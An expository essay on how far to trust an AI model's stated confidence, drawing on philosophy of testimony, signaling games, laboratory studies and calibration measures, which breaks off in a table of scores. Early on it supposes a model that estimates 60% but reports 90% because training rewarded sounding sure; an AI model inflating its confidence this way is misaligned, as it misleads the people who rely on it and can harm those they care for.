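# How well AI systems judge their own competence, and what that means for trusting what they say

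## Testimony, competence and stated confidence

People learn much of what they know from what others tell them. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for telling someone that something is so as a reason to believe it. In this sense, a stranger who gives directions to a hotel is testifying, just as a witness in court is. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, now answer questions in the same form, often with an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Deciding how far to believe these estimates takes philosophy and game theory as well as experiments on the models.

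Suppose a nurse asks a model how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The model answers "300 milligrams" and adds "I'm 90% sure." The nurse has two statements, one about the dose and one about the model, and either can be wrong when the other is right.

The model may be wrong about the dose, but that need not mislead the nurse about the risk, since a model that is right nine times in ten when it says "90%" will still be wrong one time in ten. The model may also misjudge how often it is wrong, and estimate 90% when the true figure is 60%. Or it may estimate 60% and report 90%, perhaps because its training rewarded answers that sounded sure. The nurse sees the same "90%" in both of these cases. Better self-knowledge would correct the misjudgement, but correcting the misreport requires changing how the model is rewarded for sounding sure.

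### Competence, self-assessment and honesty

The sender is the party who makes a statement, here the model, and the receiver is the party who decides whether to act on it, here the nurse. Competence is the probability that the sender is right on questions of a given kind, so the same sender's competence can vary by subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends who speak very reliably about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. A model could likewise be excellent on paracetamol and poor on chemotherapy for patients with failing kidneys.

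Self-assessment is the sender's own estimate of its competence, on one answer or on a whole task. It can part from competence in either direction. A pharmacist who is right 95 times in 100 but tells every caller to check elsewhere is a competent sender who doubts himself. A trainee in her first week who would get half the questions wrong, and knows it, has little competence and an accurate self-assessment. The level at which the estimate is made matters too. A model that is right 60% of the time overall might be right on 95% of one half of its answers and 25% of the other half, and if it can tell the halves apart, its confidence in single answers is worth far more to a receiver than the overall figure. (Agreement between confidence and frequency goes by the name of calibration.)

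Honesty means reporting what one believes to be true, including about one's own competence. It does not guarantee accuracy, because a doctor who sincerely overrates his own judgement is honest but still misleads his patients. A speaker can also say something true without believing it, and so without being honest in this sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a biology teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because the school board requires it.

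A model can state its confidence as a number, as it did with the dose. It can hedge ("probably 300 milligrams"), which leaves the nurse to guess what probability "probably" stands for. It can also abstain, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know", which suggests that its confidence fell below some level the nurse cannot see. Most users never see the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities apply to the wording of an answer. A low probability for "300" need not mean that the dose is in doubt, because the same correct dose could also begin with "Three hundred" or "About". The term stated confidence covers only what the model gives in words or numbers, not what an engineer might compute from its internals.

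### The sender-receiver game and the reliance threshold

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out economists' standard model of situations in which one party knows something and another must act. It is a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender learns a piece of private information, called its type. The receiver knows only the prior probability of each possible type. The sender chooses a message, the receiver reads it and chooses an action, and each gets a payoff that may depend on the type, the message and the action. In the case of the nurse and the AI model, the private information is the model's self-assessment, the message is "I'm 90% sure", and the action is to give the dose or withhold it.

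Let a right action gain the receiver 1, a wrong one lose 3, and inaction give 0. If p is the probability that the dose is right, giving it is worth on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is at least 0 when p is at least 0.75. That figure is the reliance threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which acting on a statement pays for the receiver. With a gain of g and a loss of l the threshold is l/(g + l), so it would fall to 0.5 if a mistake cost no more than a success gained, and rise to 0.9 if it cost nine times as much. A loss of 3 is surely too small for a serious overdose; it keeps the arithmetic easy.

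How confident a receiver needs to be before acting on an answer depends on what is at stake for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one man who must get to the bank on Saturday to pay a debt or the mob will kill him, and another who wants cash to buy his children ice cream. A fairly clear memory that the bank opens on Saturdays may be enough for the second man but not nearly enough for the first. This is one reason to want the sender to give a numerical confidence along with the answer, since two receivers can read the same "90%" and rightly do different things.

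The probability p is also the receiver's to set. It is the chance that the dose is right given that this model said "90%", and the nurse need not take that number at face value. If she does, her average result per statement depends on the sender as follows.

| Sender | Share right | Own estimate | Stated confidence | Nurse's action | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and aware of it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | gives the dose | +0.6 |
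| Competent but self-doubting | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | holds back | 0 |
| Less competent and aware of it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | holds back | 0 |
| Less competent, honestly overrates itself | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | gives the dose | −0.6 |
| Less competent, aware of it, inflates the number | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | gives the dose | −0.6 |

The receiver loses exactly as much when the sender honestly overrates its competence as when it deliberately exaggerates it. If the sender doubts itself, she loses the 0.6 she would have gained by acting, though no incident report would record that loss.

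A nurse with some experience of the model would stop taking its stated confidence so literally, and the model's makers might then change how it reports. To find which pairs of habits can last, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own and the receiver's beliefs follow from how the sender really behaves. Suppose one answer in three has a 0.9 chance of being right and the other two have a 0.6 chance. In a separating equilibrium, the two kinds of answer come with different messages, so the nurse acts only on the more reliable ones and gains 0.2 per question on average. In a pooling equilibrium, every answer comes with "90% sure", so the message carries no information. She falls back on the average chance of 0.7, which is below her threshold, and never acts, even though a third of the answers were worth acting on.

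Which outcome is possible depends largely on what the sender risks or gives up by sending the message. Sobel contrasts a doctor's framed diploma, which a fraud would risk heavy penalties to display, with a telephone message from an old friend, which takes almost no effort to leave and can say anything, whatever the facts. In Michael Spence's classic economic example, education can signal ability because less able workers find it harder to acquire. "I'm 90% sure" is more like the telephone message. It is cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing to send it and the receiver cannot check it when it arrives. It can still be informative if the model's payoffs match the nurse's, because saying "90%" about a 60% answer then lowers the model's payoff, and the separating equilibrium holds. If the model gains whenever she acts, its best strategy is to say "90%" every time, and the number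 carries no information.

The receiver may have other ways to sort good answers from bad. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, works through a small model in which a source is right with probability a, and a recipient correctly recognises true statements as true and false ones as false with probability b, believing only what passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a belief formed this way is true is

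ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

When a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, about 93% of the beliefs that pass the filter are true, so a source well below the 0.75 threshold can supply beliefs that clear it easily. A filter that is right two times in three would just reach 0.75. Iizuka cautions that whether people can spot a machine's falsehoods as they spot a human's is an empirical question, and that treating a chatbot as a person may lead them to apply the wrong filter. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that users should ideally match their trust to how trustworthy the model is, but that this is hard when they can inspect neither its training data nor its workings and its fluent conversation invites trust anyway. For a nurse who has no idea what the dose should be, b is one half, so the filter does nothing and the model's stated confidence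 may be nearly all there is to go on.

### Whether a model's output is testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether a model can testify at all. Many definitions of testimony set conditions on the speaker. C. A. J. Coady's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as influential, requires among other things that a statement be offered as evidence by someone with the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, require a speaker whom others can hold responsible. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that anyone who asserts something commits to defending it with reasons, and that a machine cannot make this commitment because it can feel no remorse and nobody can punish it. On their view, its output is like the squawk of a parrot that has learned to say "That is red" in front of red things.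 A listener can infer something from the squawk, but the parrot has not told anybody anything, and a model's output becomes a reason to act only once a person vouches for it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that language models tuned for correctness may produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, but that these models do not assert anything because the people who deal with them cannot sanction them.

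Christopher Green focuses on the hearer. In his example, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a credit card company's computer phones a customer about suspicious charges. Green argues that if a clerk had called instead, the customer's belief would have had the same content and been equally good as knowledge. It would also have come from the same mental ability and felt no different, so he sees no use for a category separate from testimony. Opponents reply that testimony is a speech act and needs a conscious speaker. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, coins the term "AI-testimony" for output that states a proposition, reaches the receiver with no other human directly involved, and comes across as human speech would. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new definitions help much.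 If a student hands in an essay that a model wrote, and the professor learns something from it about Soviet media, Freiman's definition may exclude the case merely because the student picked the text. Bell proposes that philosophers treat AI systems by default as if they were testifiers, without claiming that they literally are, and drop the comparison wherever a known difference is relevant to the question.

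The nurse still has to decide about the dose, whichever of them is right. If a person must vouch for the model, that person needs grounds. Sparrow and Flenady allow that it may be enough for someone with a record of sound judgement to have observed the machine's reliability over time. That person would be judging the machine's competence. If machines do testify, the nurse must decide, as with any speaker, whether she needs positive reasons to think the model reliable or may believe it until she has a reason for doubt. A record of overconfident answers would be such a reason. Bell's approach applies the concepts by analogy, treating the reliability of outputs like an expert's competence and outputs marked as high-confidence like an expert's assertions. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that only agents can be trusted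 but that people can still rely on machinery, and the 0.75 threshold applies to a thermometer as well as to a doctor.

The dispute affects what "honesty" can mean here, because a model without intentions cannot lie in the ordinary sense. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) avoids a similar difficulty by turning the philosophy of testimony into conditions on a system's outputs, "without attributing beliefs, intentions, or moral agency" to it. Honesty can be defined in a similar way, as a match between the confidence a model states and its internal estimate, if it has one. A mismatch can harm the child whether or not there was any intent to deceive the nurse.

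## Why trust can turn on whether the sender knows its own competence

A nurse may doubt a model's answer for different reasons. The model may have learned too little about children's doses, it may not have taken the child's weight into account, or it may give figures that it does not judge to be right. Lahno (2012), in *Simple Games of Information Transmission*, concludes from simple game-theoretic models that not all of these doubts are reasons to rely on the answer less.

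Lahno writes that a receiver may have to trust in a sender's integrity, competence, willingness to make an effort, and honesty. Lahno considers trust in honesty and integrity more basic in one respect, because doubts about them can directly affect how ready a rational receiver is to rely on what the sender says, while doubts about competence or effort have no direct effect on their own.

A less competent sender does not necessarily fall below the reliance threshold sooner, even though competence and the threshold are both probabilities of being right. The receiver relies on statements, and the sender chooses which statements to make. For example, a visitor who asks strangers for directions to a small hotel knows that most of them have never heard of it. She can still follow the directions she gets as long as each stranger can tell whether he knows the hotel, because people who don't know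 the way generally say so.

### Three premises

The fourfold distinction and the result about reliance come from Lahno. The argument below is a reconstruction of why such a result can hold, and its premises are inferences from how sender-receiver games work.

1. *Shared aims.* The sender wants the receiver to act well, by the receiver's own standards.
2. *Self-knowledge.* On each question, the sender knows whether it is competent.
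3. *Free silence.* The sender loses nothing by saying nothing, or by saying "I don't know".

A sender that shares the receiver's interests and knows its own competence gains nothing by answering a question it will probably get wrong, because the receiver's loss is also its own. It can skip such questions without losing anything, so it speaks only when it is competent, and the receiver can rely on whatever it asserts. If competence is rare, she hears from the sender less often but has no reason to discount what she hears. The same reasoning applies when competence depends on effort. A pharmacist who has not looked up a drug interaction normally knows that he hasn't, and if he shares the caller's aims, he will say so or look it up.

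The argument fails if the sender does not share the nurse's aims, because a sender who gains from being believed has a motive to speak regardless of what it knows. But the argument still holds if silence carries a small penalty, such as slight embarrassment. Suppose the sender shares the nurse's payoffs, a gain of 1 for a right action and a loss of 3 for a wrong one, but also loses an amount c each time it says nothing. On a question where it has an even chance of being right, speaking is worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 to it. It therefore prefers silence as long as c is below 1, which is the nurse's gain from a right dose.

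Failures of self-knowledge are harder to fix. A sender that misjudges its competence breaks the rule "speak only when competent" even when it does its best to follow it, so neither better motives nor a smaller penalty for staying silent would help.

The premise that the sender knows its own competence is also more demanding when competence comes in degrees. If the sender can only speak or keep quiet, "competent" has to mean "above this receiver's threshold", so the sender must know her stakes as well as its own abilities. If it could state its confidence as a number, it would not need to know her stakes, but the number would still have to be accurate.

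Lahno's result concerns only the direct effect of doubts about competence, so those doubts could still have indirect effects. *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) gives an example, a cheap talk game in which the sender may know nothing, and that possibility changes what an informed sender chooses to say. Whether the receiver is worse off depends on what the uninformed sender wants. If the uninformed sender prefers the receiver to take higher actions whatever the facts, both the receiver and the informed sender do worse than they would if the sender were certain to be informed. The harm comes from ignorance combined with a motive to speak, so it is compatible with Lahno's result.

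### A sender that is competent three times in ten

In this hypothetical example, a sender is competent on 30% of the questions it receives and answers those correctly 95% of the time. It is right on 50% of the rest, which for yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin toss. The nurse's reliance threshold is 0.75.

If the sender speaks only when it is competent, its statements are 95% reliable. Each statement the nurse acts on is worth 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.8 to her, which averages 0.24 per question when silences count as zero. If the sender were competent on only 1% of questions, it would be less useful, since she would gain only 0.008 per question, but its statements would still be 95% reliable and no riskier to believe.

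The sender might instead misjudge itself and also answer in half of the cases where it is incompetent. Out of 100 questions, it would then answer 30 competently and get 28.5 of them right on average. It would answer another 35 essentially by guessing and get 17.5 right. In total, 46 of its 65 answers would be right, or about 71%, which is below the threshold. Acting on all of them would leave the nurse worse off by 0.11 per question, so she does better to ignore the sender altogether, including the 30 answers that were nearly all correct.

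In general, let q be the chance that the sender is competent and s the share of its incompetent cases in which it speaks anyway. Its statements are then right with probability

(0.95q + 0.5(1 − q)s) / (q + (1 − q)s).

When s is 0, q cancels out and the result is 0.95, so doubts about competence don't affect the receiver's decision. When s is above 0, the result depends on q. Setting the expression equal to 0.75 gives the largest s that the nurse can tolerate, 0.8q/(1 − q), which is about 34% when q = 0.3.

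| Chance that the sender is competent | Share of incompetent cases in which it may speak before reliance stops paying | Reliability if it always speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 52.3% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 54.5% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 72.5% |
| 0.6 | any share | 77.0% |

The less often a sender is competent, the more consistently it must stay silent when it isn't, or the nurse will lose by relying on it. A sender that is competent on one question in twenty has to stay silent on about 96% of the others. At the bottom of the table, the sender is competent so often that she gains by relying on it even if it always speaks. Its self-knowledge then no longer affects her decision, but it still affects how much she gains. With q at 0.6, she gains 0.08 per question from a sender that always speaks and 0.48 from one that speaks only when competent.

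In all of these cases, relying on the sender is worthwhile when the probability that it is competent, given that it has spoken, is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. A sender with q = 0.6 is above that threshold before it speaks, but one with q = 0.3 reaches it only if its decision to speak is strong enough evidence that it is competent.

The nurse may also be unsure whether the sender knows its own competence. Suppose it either speaks only when competent or always speaks, with q at 0.3 in both cases. She should rely on it only if she thinks the chance that it speaks only when competent is about 66% or more. Since q is the same in both cases, her decision depends on how likely she thinks it is that the sender knows its own competence.

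A sender can fail the nurse without being boastful. If it knows its overall record but can't tell which cases it is competent in, it expects to be right 63.5% of the time. If it shares the nurse's aims, it stays silent on every question, and she misses out on the 0.24 per question that a more discerning sender would have given her. If it instead believes its overall record is 80%, it answers every question, and she loses 0.46 per question by acting on its answers.

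### Faulkner's testimony game and Hawley's criticism

Philosophers have often located the problem of trust in the speaker's motives instead. Paul Faulkner does so with a "testimony game" modelled on the trust game from experimental economics. *The Trust Game and the Testimony Game* (Hawley, 2012) describes both. In the trust game, the first player has £10 and can pass any part of it to a second player. The experimenter quadruples whatever she passes, so if she passes £4, he receives £16. He can then return some of it or keep it all. A second player who cares only about money keeps it all, and a first player who expects this passes nothing, although both could have ended up richer. In experiments, many people pass money and some return it.

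In the testimony game, the audience moves first. She starts with no opinion on some question, which is better than having a false belief. She can stay neutral by ignoring the speaker, or she can give him some credence. If she does, he can either be trustworthy or take the benefits of being believed and give nothing in return.

Faulkner explains in *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues, 2012) that the conflict arises because audiences want information while speakers want influence. Arnon Keren had objected that information, unlike money, can be shared without loss, so a game about sharing information cannot have the same payoffs as one about sharing money. Faulkner replies that the conflict does not depend on scarcity. Being believed serves the speaker's purposes whether or not the belief is true, and a commitment to sincerity only restricts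 him, so he does better to tell the truth only when it suits him. Unless the audience knows something more about him, such as that he is kind, it seems bound to disbelieve him.

Faulkner's game therefore drops the assumption that the speaker and listener share aims. It leaves out speakers who want to be trustworthy but can't manage it, because the speaker's only choice is whether to be trustworthy. Solving Faulkner's problem completely wouldn't reduce the nurse's difficulty, since the sender that guesses in half its incompetent cases already shares her aims.

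Faulkner's later work does make room for such a speaker. In *Testimony and Trust* (Faulkner, 2020), telling someone the truth involves a commitment to getting it right, which presupposes the ability to do so. A hearer who trusted a speaker will still feel let down if she finds out that his correct answer was a wild guess. Trust can go wrong because the speaker lies, or because he does not know the answer and so cannot meet the responsibility he has taken on. To the hearer, either case may look exactly like one in which the speaker knows. Someone who wrongly believes that he knows takes on that responsibility in good faith, and his manner may not reveal the mistake.

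Hawley thinks the two games differ too much for Faulkner's purposes. The most important difference here is the order of play. In the trust game the investor moves first and the other player responds, but in testimony the speaker has already spoken when the audience decides whether to trust him, so he cannot reward her for doing so. However, she knows that he volunteered an assertion, which is evidence no investor has.

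Hawley makes this point about trustworthiness, but the worked example extends it to competence. The chance that the sender was competent was 0.3 before it spoke. After it spoke, that chance was 1 if it knew its own competence perfectly, and 0.46 if it also spoke in half the cases where it was incompetent. A model that answers every prompt does not choose when to speak, so the fact that it answered gives the nurse no evidence of its competence. Its stated confidence, or its willingness to abstain on other questions, would have to provide the evidence that a human speaker's choice to speak provides.

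The trust game also differs from conversation over longer runs of exchanges. An investor who never takes a risk still keeps £10 every time, whereas someone who never believes anybody ends up with very few beliefs. Cash has its full value in a single round, but a speaker may tell the truth once just because it suits him, as when he boasts of a real achievement, so his trustworthiness shows only over several exchanges. People in conversation also take turns as speaker and audience, while players in the trust game keep the same roles.

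Hawley argues that these differences weaken Faulkner's case against a default entitlement to believe what others say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with a stranger who tells you that your team won last night's game, when you have no reason to trust or doubt him. Believing him by default seems reasonable, partly because a person who reports a score usually knows whether he saw the match. It seems less reasonable if the stranger offers a diagnosis, since he could easily be wrong and get no sign of it. How far a default entitlement should extend may depend on how well that kind of speaker can judge his own competence.

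### When sender and receiver disagree about the sender's competence

Kawamura (2015), in *Confidence and competence in communication*, examines what happens when a sender and a receiver want the same outcome and sending a message carries no penalty, but they disagree about how competent the sender is. The unknown is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees a signal σ, which either equals θ or is a random number unrelated to θ, and neither party can tell which. The sender puts the chance of a correct signal at c, the receiver puts it at r, and each knows the other's estimate. The sender sends a message, the receiver chooses an action y, and both lose (y − θ)², so both want y as close to θ as possible.

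If c is above r, the receiver considers the sender overconfident, and if c is below r, underconfident. Kawamura does not assume that the receiver's figure is correct. If the sender's figure is correct, the receiver relies on the sender too little when c is above r and too much when c is below r.

A receiver who learned the signal would choose

y = rσ + (1 − r)/2,

which mixes the signal with the average value of one half according to how far she trusts it. The sender would like her to use c in place of r. When the two figures are equal, the sender has no reason to shade its report, and there is an equilibrium in which it reveals its signal exactly. This holds however low the shared figure is. Poor competence makes the receiver move less in response to a message, but it does not corrupt the message. Kawamura's sender knows itself in a weaker sense than the three premises require, because it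 knows only how often its signals are correct and cannot pick out the bad ones. Agreement on that average is enough for candid reporting, though it cannot turn a 60% source into a 95% one.

When c and r differ, the sender stops reporting truthfully, even though nobody has a selfish motive. Suppose c is 0.9, r is 0.6 and the signal is 0.9. The sender wants an action of 0.86, but a receiver who believed a truthful report would choose 0.74. If she took messages literally, the sender would report 1.0 to raise her action to 0.80. But she knows this, so she discounts high reports. An underconfident sender thinks the receiver gives its reports too much weight, so it reports a value closer to the middle than the signal it saw.

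In equilibrium, messages therefore reveal only which interval the signal falls in. If the intervals have boundaries a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, a sender whose signal lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages on either side of it. Kawamura shows that this fixes how the length of each interval compares with the one before it:

(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ) − (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) = (4(c − r)/r)(aᵢ − ½).

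If the sender is overconfident, the right-hand side is positive above one half, so the intervals widen towards the ends of the scale and extreme messages are less informative than moderate ones. If the sender is underconfident, the intervals narrow towards the ends, and moderate messages are less informative than extreme ones.

In one of Kawamura's examples, the receiver is certain that the sender's signal is correct, but the sender puts the chance at 0.55. They can sustain three messages, which amount to "low", "not sure" and "high". The sender says "low" only if its signal is below 1/12 and "high" only if it is above 11/12, so the receiver hears "not sure" five times in six. Her expected squared error is 0.0483, compared with 0.0833 without communication. If she allowed only "low" and "high", divided at one half, it would fall to 0.0208. She does better when the sender cannot say it is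 unsure, because its doubts do not show when it is likely to be wrong.

If the sender lowers its estimate of its own competence to 0.40, it prefers to stay silent. It expects the receiver to overreact to an answer, so it calculates an expected loss of 0.0958 if it answers a two-way question and 0.0833 if it says nothing. Kawamura offers this as one explanation of why people with low confidence avoid speaking, even when speaking carries no penalty. Each time the sender stays silent, a receiver who was right about its competence would lose useful information.

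The two-way question works at any level of misjudgement as long as the aims are shared, because a sender with only two messages can't exaggerate or moderate. In extreme cases, the sender can convey little more than an answer to this question. It is the only informative equilibrium when c is no more than half of r, and the best equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to it when an entirely certain sender faces a receiver who gives it almost no credit.

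Overconfidence can even help the receiver when the sender is biased. Kawamura adds a bias b, the amount by which the sender wants every action to exceed what the facts warrant. When c equals r, the sender can convey some information as long as b is below r/4. If the sender is overconfident, the limit rises to (2c − r)/4. For r = 0.6, the limit is 0.15 when c is also 0.6 and 0.20 when c is 0.7. A sender that sees a low signal wants to overstate it because of its bias and understate it because of its overconfidence, and these effects partly cancel. Slight overconfidence therefore leaves the receiver better off when the bias is moderate, which Kawamura suggests may be why overconfident experts survive.

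The receiver in Kawamura's model knows exactly how much the sender overrates itself, at least by her own estimate, and adjusts for it. The losses in the model are those that remain after she adjusts. A nurse who takes an AI's "90% sure" at face value is worse off than anyone in Kawamura's model, and so is one who knows that the AI overrates itself but not by how much.

### Two well-meaning senders in the laboratory

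Grabova (2023), in *Confidence and Communication*, tested a related situation with 474 participants, most of them undergraduates. They first had seven minutes to solve 14 pattern-completion puzzles like those in intelligence tests, and then estimated their chance of having outscored a randomly drawn participant. Grabova then grouped two "experts" with a "decision maker". The state of the world was either a or b, with equal probability. The expert with the higher puzzle score received a signal about the state that was always correct, and the other received one that was correct half the time. Neither expert knew which kind of signal they had.

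Each expert decided whether to forward his signal, which he could not alter. If only one expert forwarded his signal, the decision maker saw that one. If both or neither did, she saw one of the two at random. She then stated how likely the signal was to be true. All three had the same chance of winning 8 euros, and that chance rose with the accuracy of her judgement. The experts therefore wanted the better informed one to forward his signal and the other to withhold his.

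The baseline condition used hard puzzles, and the second used easier ones to raise participants' confidence. On average, participants gave themselves a 37% chance of having done better than the other person on the hard puzzles and a 63% chance on the easier ones, although the average chance of doing better cannot exceed one half. In the third condition, Grabova told each expert whether he was the higher or the lower scorer before he chose. In the fourth, an expert earned 2 euros extra if the decision maker saw his signal. The last three columns of the table give the shares of experts who forwarded their signals and the share of groups in which only the right expert did.

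| Condition | Higher scorer speaks | Lower scorer speaks | Only the higher scorer speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles | 51% | 49% | 28% |
| Easy puzzles | 98% | 67% | 33% |
| Hard puzzles, bonus for being seen | 67% | 60% | 31% |
| Hard puzzles, feedback on rank | 100% | 17% | 83% |

With hard puzzles and no feedback, the well-informed experts spoke hardly more often than those whose information was no better than a coin toss. They all had good reason to help the decision maker and could stay silent without penalty, so the problem was that they didn't know how competent they were. Feedback gave them that knowledge and changed nothing else, including what they knew about the state of the world. Under the rules of the experiment, the decision maker's signal is certain to be right when only the higher scorer speaks, 75% likely to be right when both or neither do, and 50% likely when only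 the lower scorer does. Applied to the shares of groups that Grabova reports, these rules give an expected accuracy with hard puzzles of about 76% without feedback and about 96% with it.

Easy puzzles raised experts' confidence, and expected accuracy with them was about 83%, higher than with hard puzzles. More of the weaker experts spoke, but so did almost all of the stronger ones. With hard puzzles, nearly half of the stronger experts had withheld their correct signals. They had underrated their own rank by 18 percentage points on average. The main failure in the baseline condition was that competent people held back, and a uniform boost in confidence happened to correct it. The same boost would probably do harm where most senders overrate themselves.

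The bonus was a quarter of the shared prize, so experts gave up a good deal by keeping quiet. They forwarded 64% of their signals, compared with 50% without the bonus, and their choices followed their beliefs about their own rank less closely. Accuracy stayed at about 76%. However, the decision to speak conveyed almost no information even without the bonus, so the bonus could do little to make it less informative. Testing the bonus on experts who knew their rank would have been more revealing.

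Decision makers noticed that feedback improved the advice they received, but on average they underestimated its accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.08). The exact percentages are rough because each condition had only about 40 groups, but the gap between 28% and 83% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

### Is self-assessment just more competence?

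Someone could accept all this and still hold that competence matters as much as before. A sender can be good or bad at judging whether it is competent at paediatric doses. The nurse who asks "Does it know when it knows?" is therefore still asking about a kind of competence, and would need further assurance about it. On this view, the self-knowledge premise only hides the receiver's doubt by assuming that the sender judges its own competence well.

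This is partly right. Self-knowledge is an ability, and the receiver needs grounds for believing the sender has it, which no argument from good intentions can provide. But it is a different ability from answering the questions correctly. In the worked example, two senders can each be competent on 30% of questions and have the same 63.5% chance of being right overall if they must answer everything. The one that knows its limits gives the nurse statements that are 95% reliable, while the other's statements are not worth acting on. Conversely, a sender competent on 5% of questions and another competent on 60% are equally safe to believe if both know when to stay silent. Grabova's feedback separated the two abilities in real people by raising their self-knowledge without changing the accuracy of any signal. The experimenter gave them that knowledge, so the result does not show that they could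 have acquired it by themselves.

A later paper, *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014), gives a way to measure the two abilities separately. It treats an expert's yes-or-no judgement like a medical test, with one rate of saying "yes" when the answer is yes and another of saying "no" when the answer is no. The judgement is evidence only if the two rates add up to more than 1. Otherwise, the expert is no more likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes than when it is no.

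Lahno applies this to judgements about the world, but it works equally well for a sender's decision to speak, if we treat that decision as the sender's judgement that it is competent. The two rates are then how often the sender speaks when it is competent and how often it stays silent when it is not. In Grabova's groups with hard puzzles, both rates were 0.51, for a sum of 1.02, so a forwarded signal was almost no evidence that its sender was well informed. The sum was 1.31 with easy puzzles and 1.83 with feedback. None of these figures depends on how accurate the signals were, so a receiver can score a sender's answers and its silences separately if she can later find out which answers were right and what the sender would have said when it stayed silent.

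The objection is stronger given how people actually differ. Grabova cites Kruger and Dunning's research, in which people with limited skill overestimated themselves relative to others and highly skilled people did so less. A pharmacist may need the same knowledge to notice a wrong dose as to give the right one. If so, self-assessment fails most often in the least competent senders, and those are the senders whose competence the argument was supposed to make unimportant. The same pattern appears in Grabova's own data, where lower scorers overrated themselves more than higher scorers did in every condition. However, the pattern is partly built into the measure, because people at the bottom of a ranking can only overestimate their position and people at the top can only underestimate it.

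Lahno (2014) also distinguishes an expert's competence, in the narrower sense of the capacity to process information correctly, from the expert's opportunity, the circumstances that give access to that information. People can often judge their own opportunity more easily than their competence. The stranger in the street knows whether he has ever walked past the hotel, and a nurse knows whether she has read the chart. It is harder for her to tell whether she has drawn the right conclusion from it, because a mistaken inference can feel just like a sound one. The self-knowledge premise is therefore most plausible for simple reports of what somebody saw or looked up, and least plausible for expert judgement, where receivers are least able to check the answer themselves. A language model that produces a dose has no obvious counterpart to remembering whether it read the chart, and experiments are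 needed to find out how well it can judge itself.

A receiver also cannot assume that a sender with a good record on one subject is reliable about everything. The usual argument for following the majority of experts assumes that an expert's probability of being right does not depend on what he says, so that a forecaster is as reliable when he predicts a thunderstorm as when he predicts none. Lahno regards this as a very strong assumption that fails even for people who rightly count as competent. The same caution applies to self-assessment. A nurse who has learned to trust a sender's silences about paracetamol has learned little about how reliable its confidence is on chemotherapy.

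## Calibration, discrimination and what a good record proves

To find out how well a sender judges itself, a receiver needs a record of its past answers, showing how confident it said it was each time and whether it was right. A sender is calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right, and the same goes for every other figure it uses. In symbols, for every stated confidence c,

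P(right | stated confidence c) = c.

Calibration applies only to groups of answers, and a model's confidence reports can be calibrated yet give users very little information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence gives no clue which answers are wrong. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its overall level.

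### Three senders with the same accuracy

Suppose senders A, B and C answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. A gives every answer a confidence of 60%. B gives 90% to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. C sorts the answers as B does, but gives 99% where B gives 90% and 80% where B gives 30%.

If the nurse takes the reports at face value, with the same payoffs and 0.75 threshold as before, she never acts on A's answers and gains nothing. She acts on the better half of B's answers and gains 45 − 15 = 30. She acts on all of C's answers and loses 120 − 60 = 60.

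Researchers mostly use four measures to describe such records. Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. For C it is 0.895 − 0.6 = 0.295. For the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin m a weight equal to its share of the N answers:

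ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|.

C's gaps are 0.09 and 0.50, and each applies to half of the answers, so its ECE is also 0.295.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one got the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with ties counting half. B's record contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs, of which 1,575 win and 750 tie, so its AUROC is 0.81. C ranks the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.81. A produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

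The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A's score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

| Sender | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | Nurse's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
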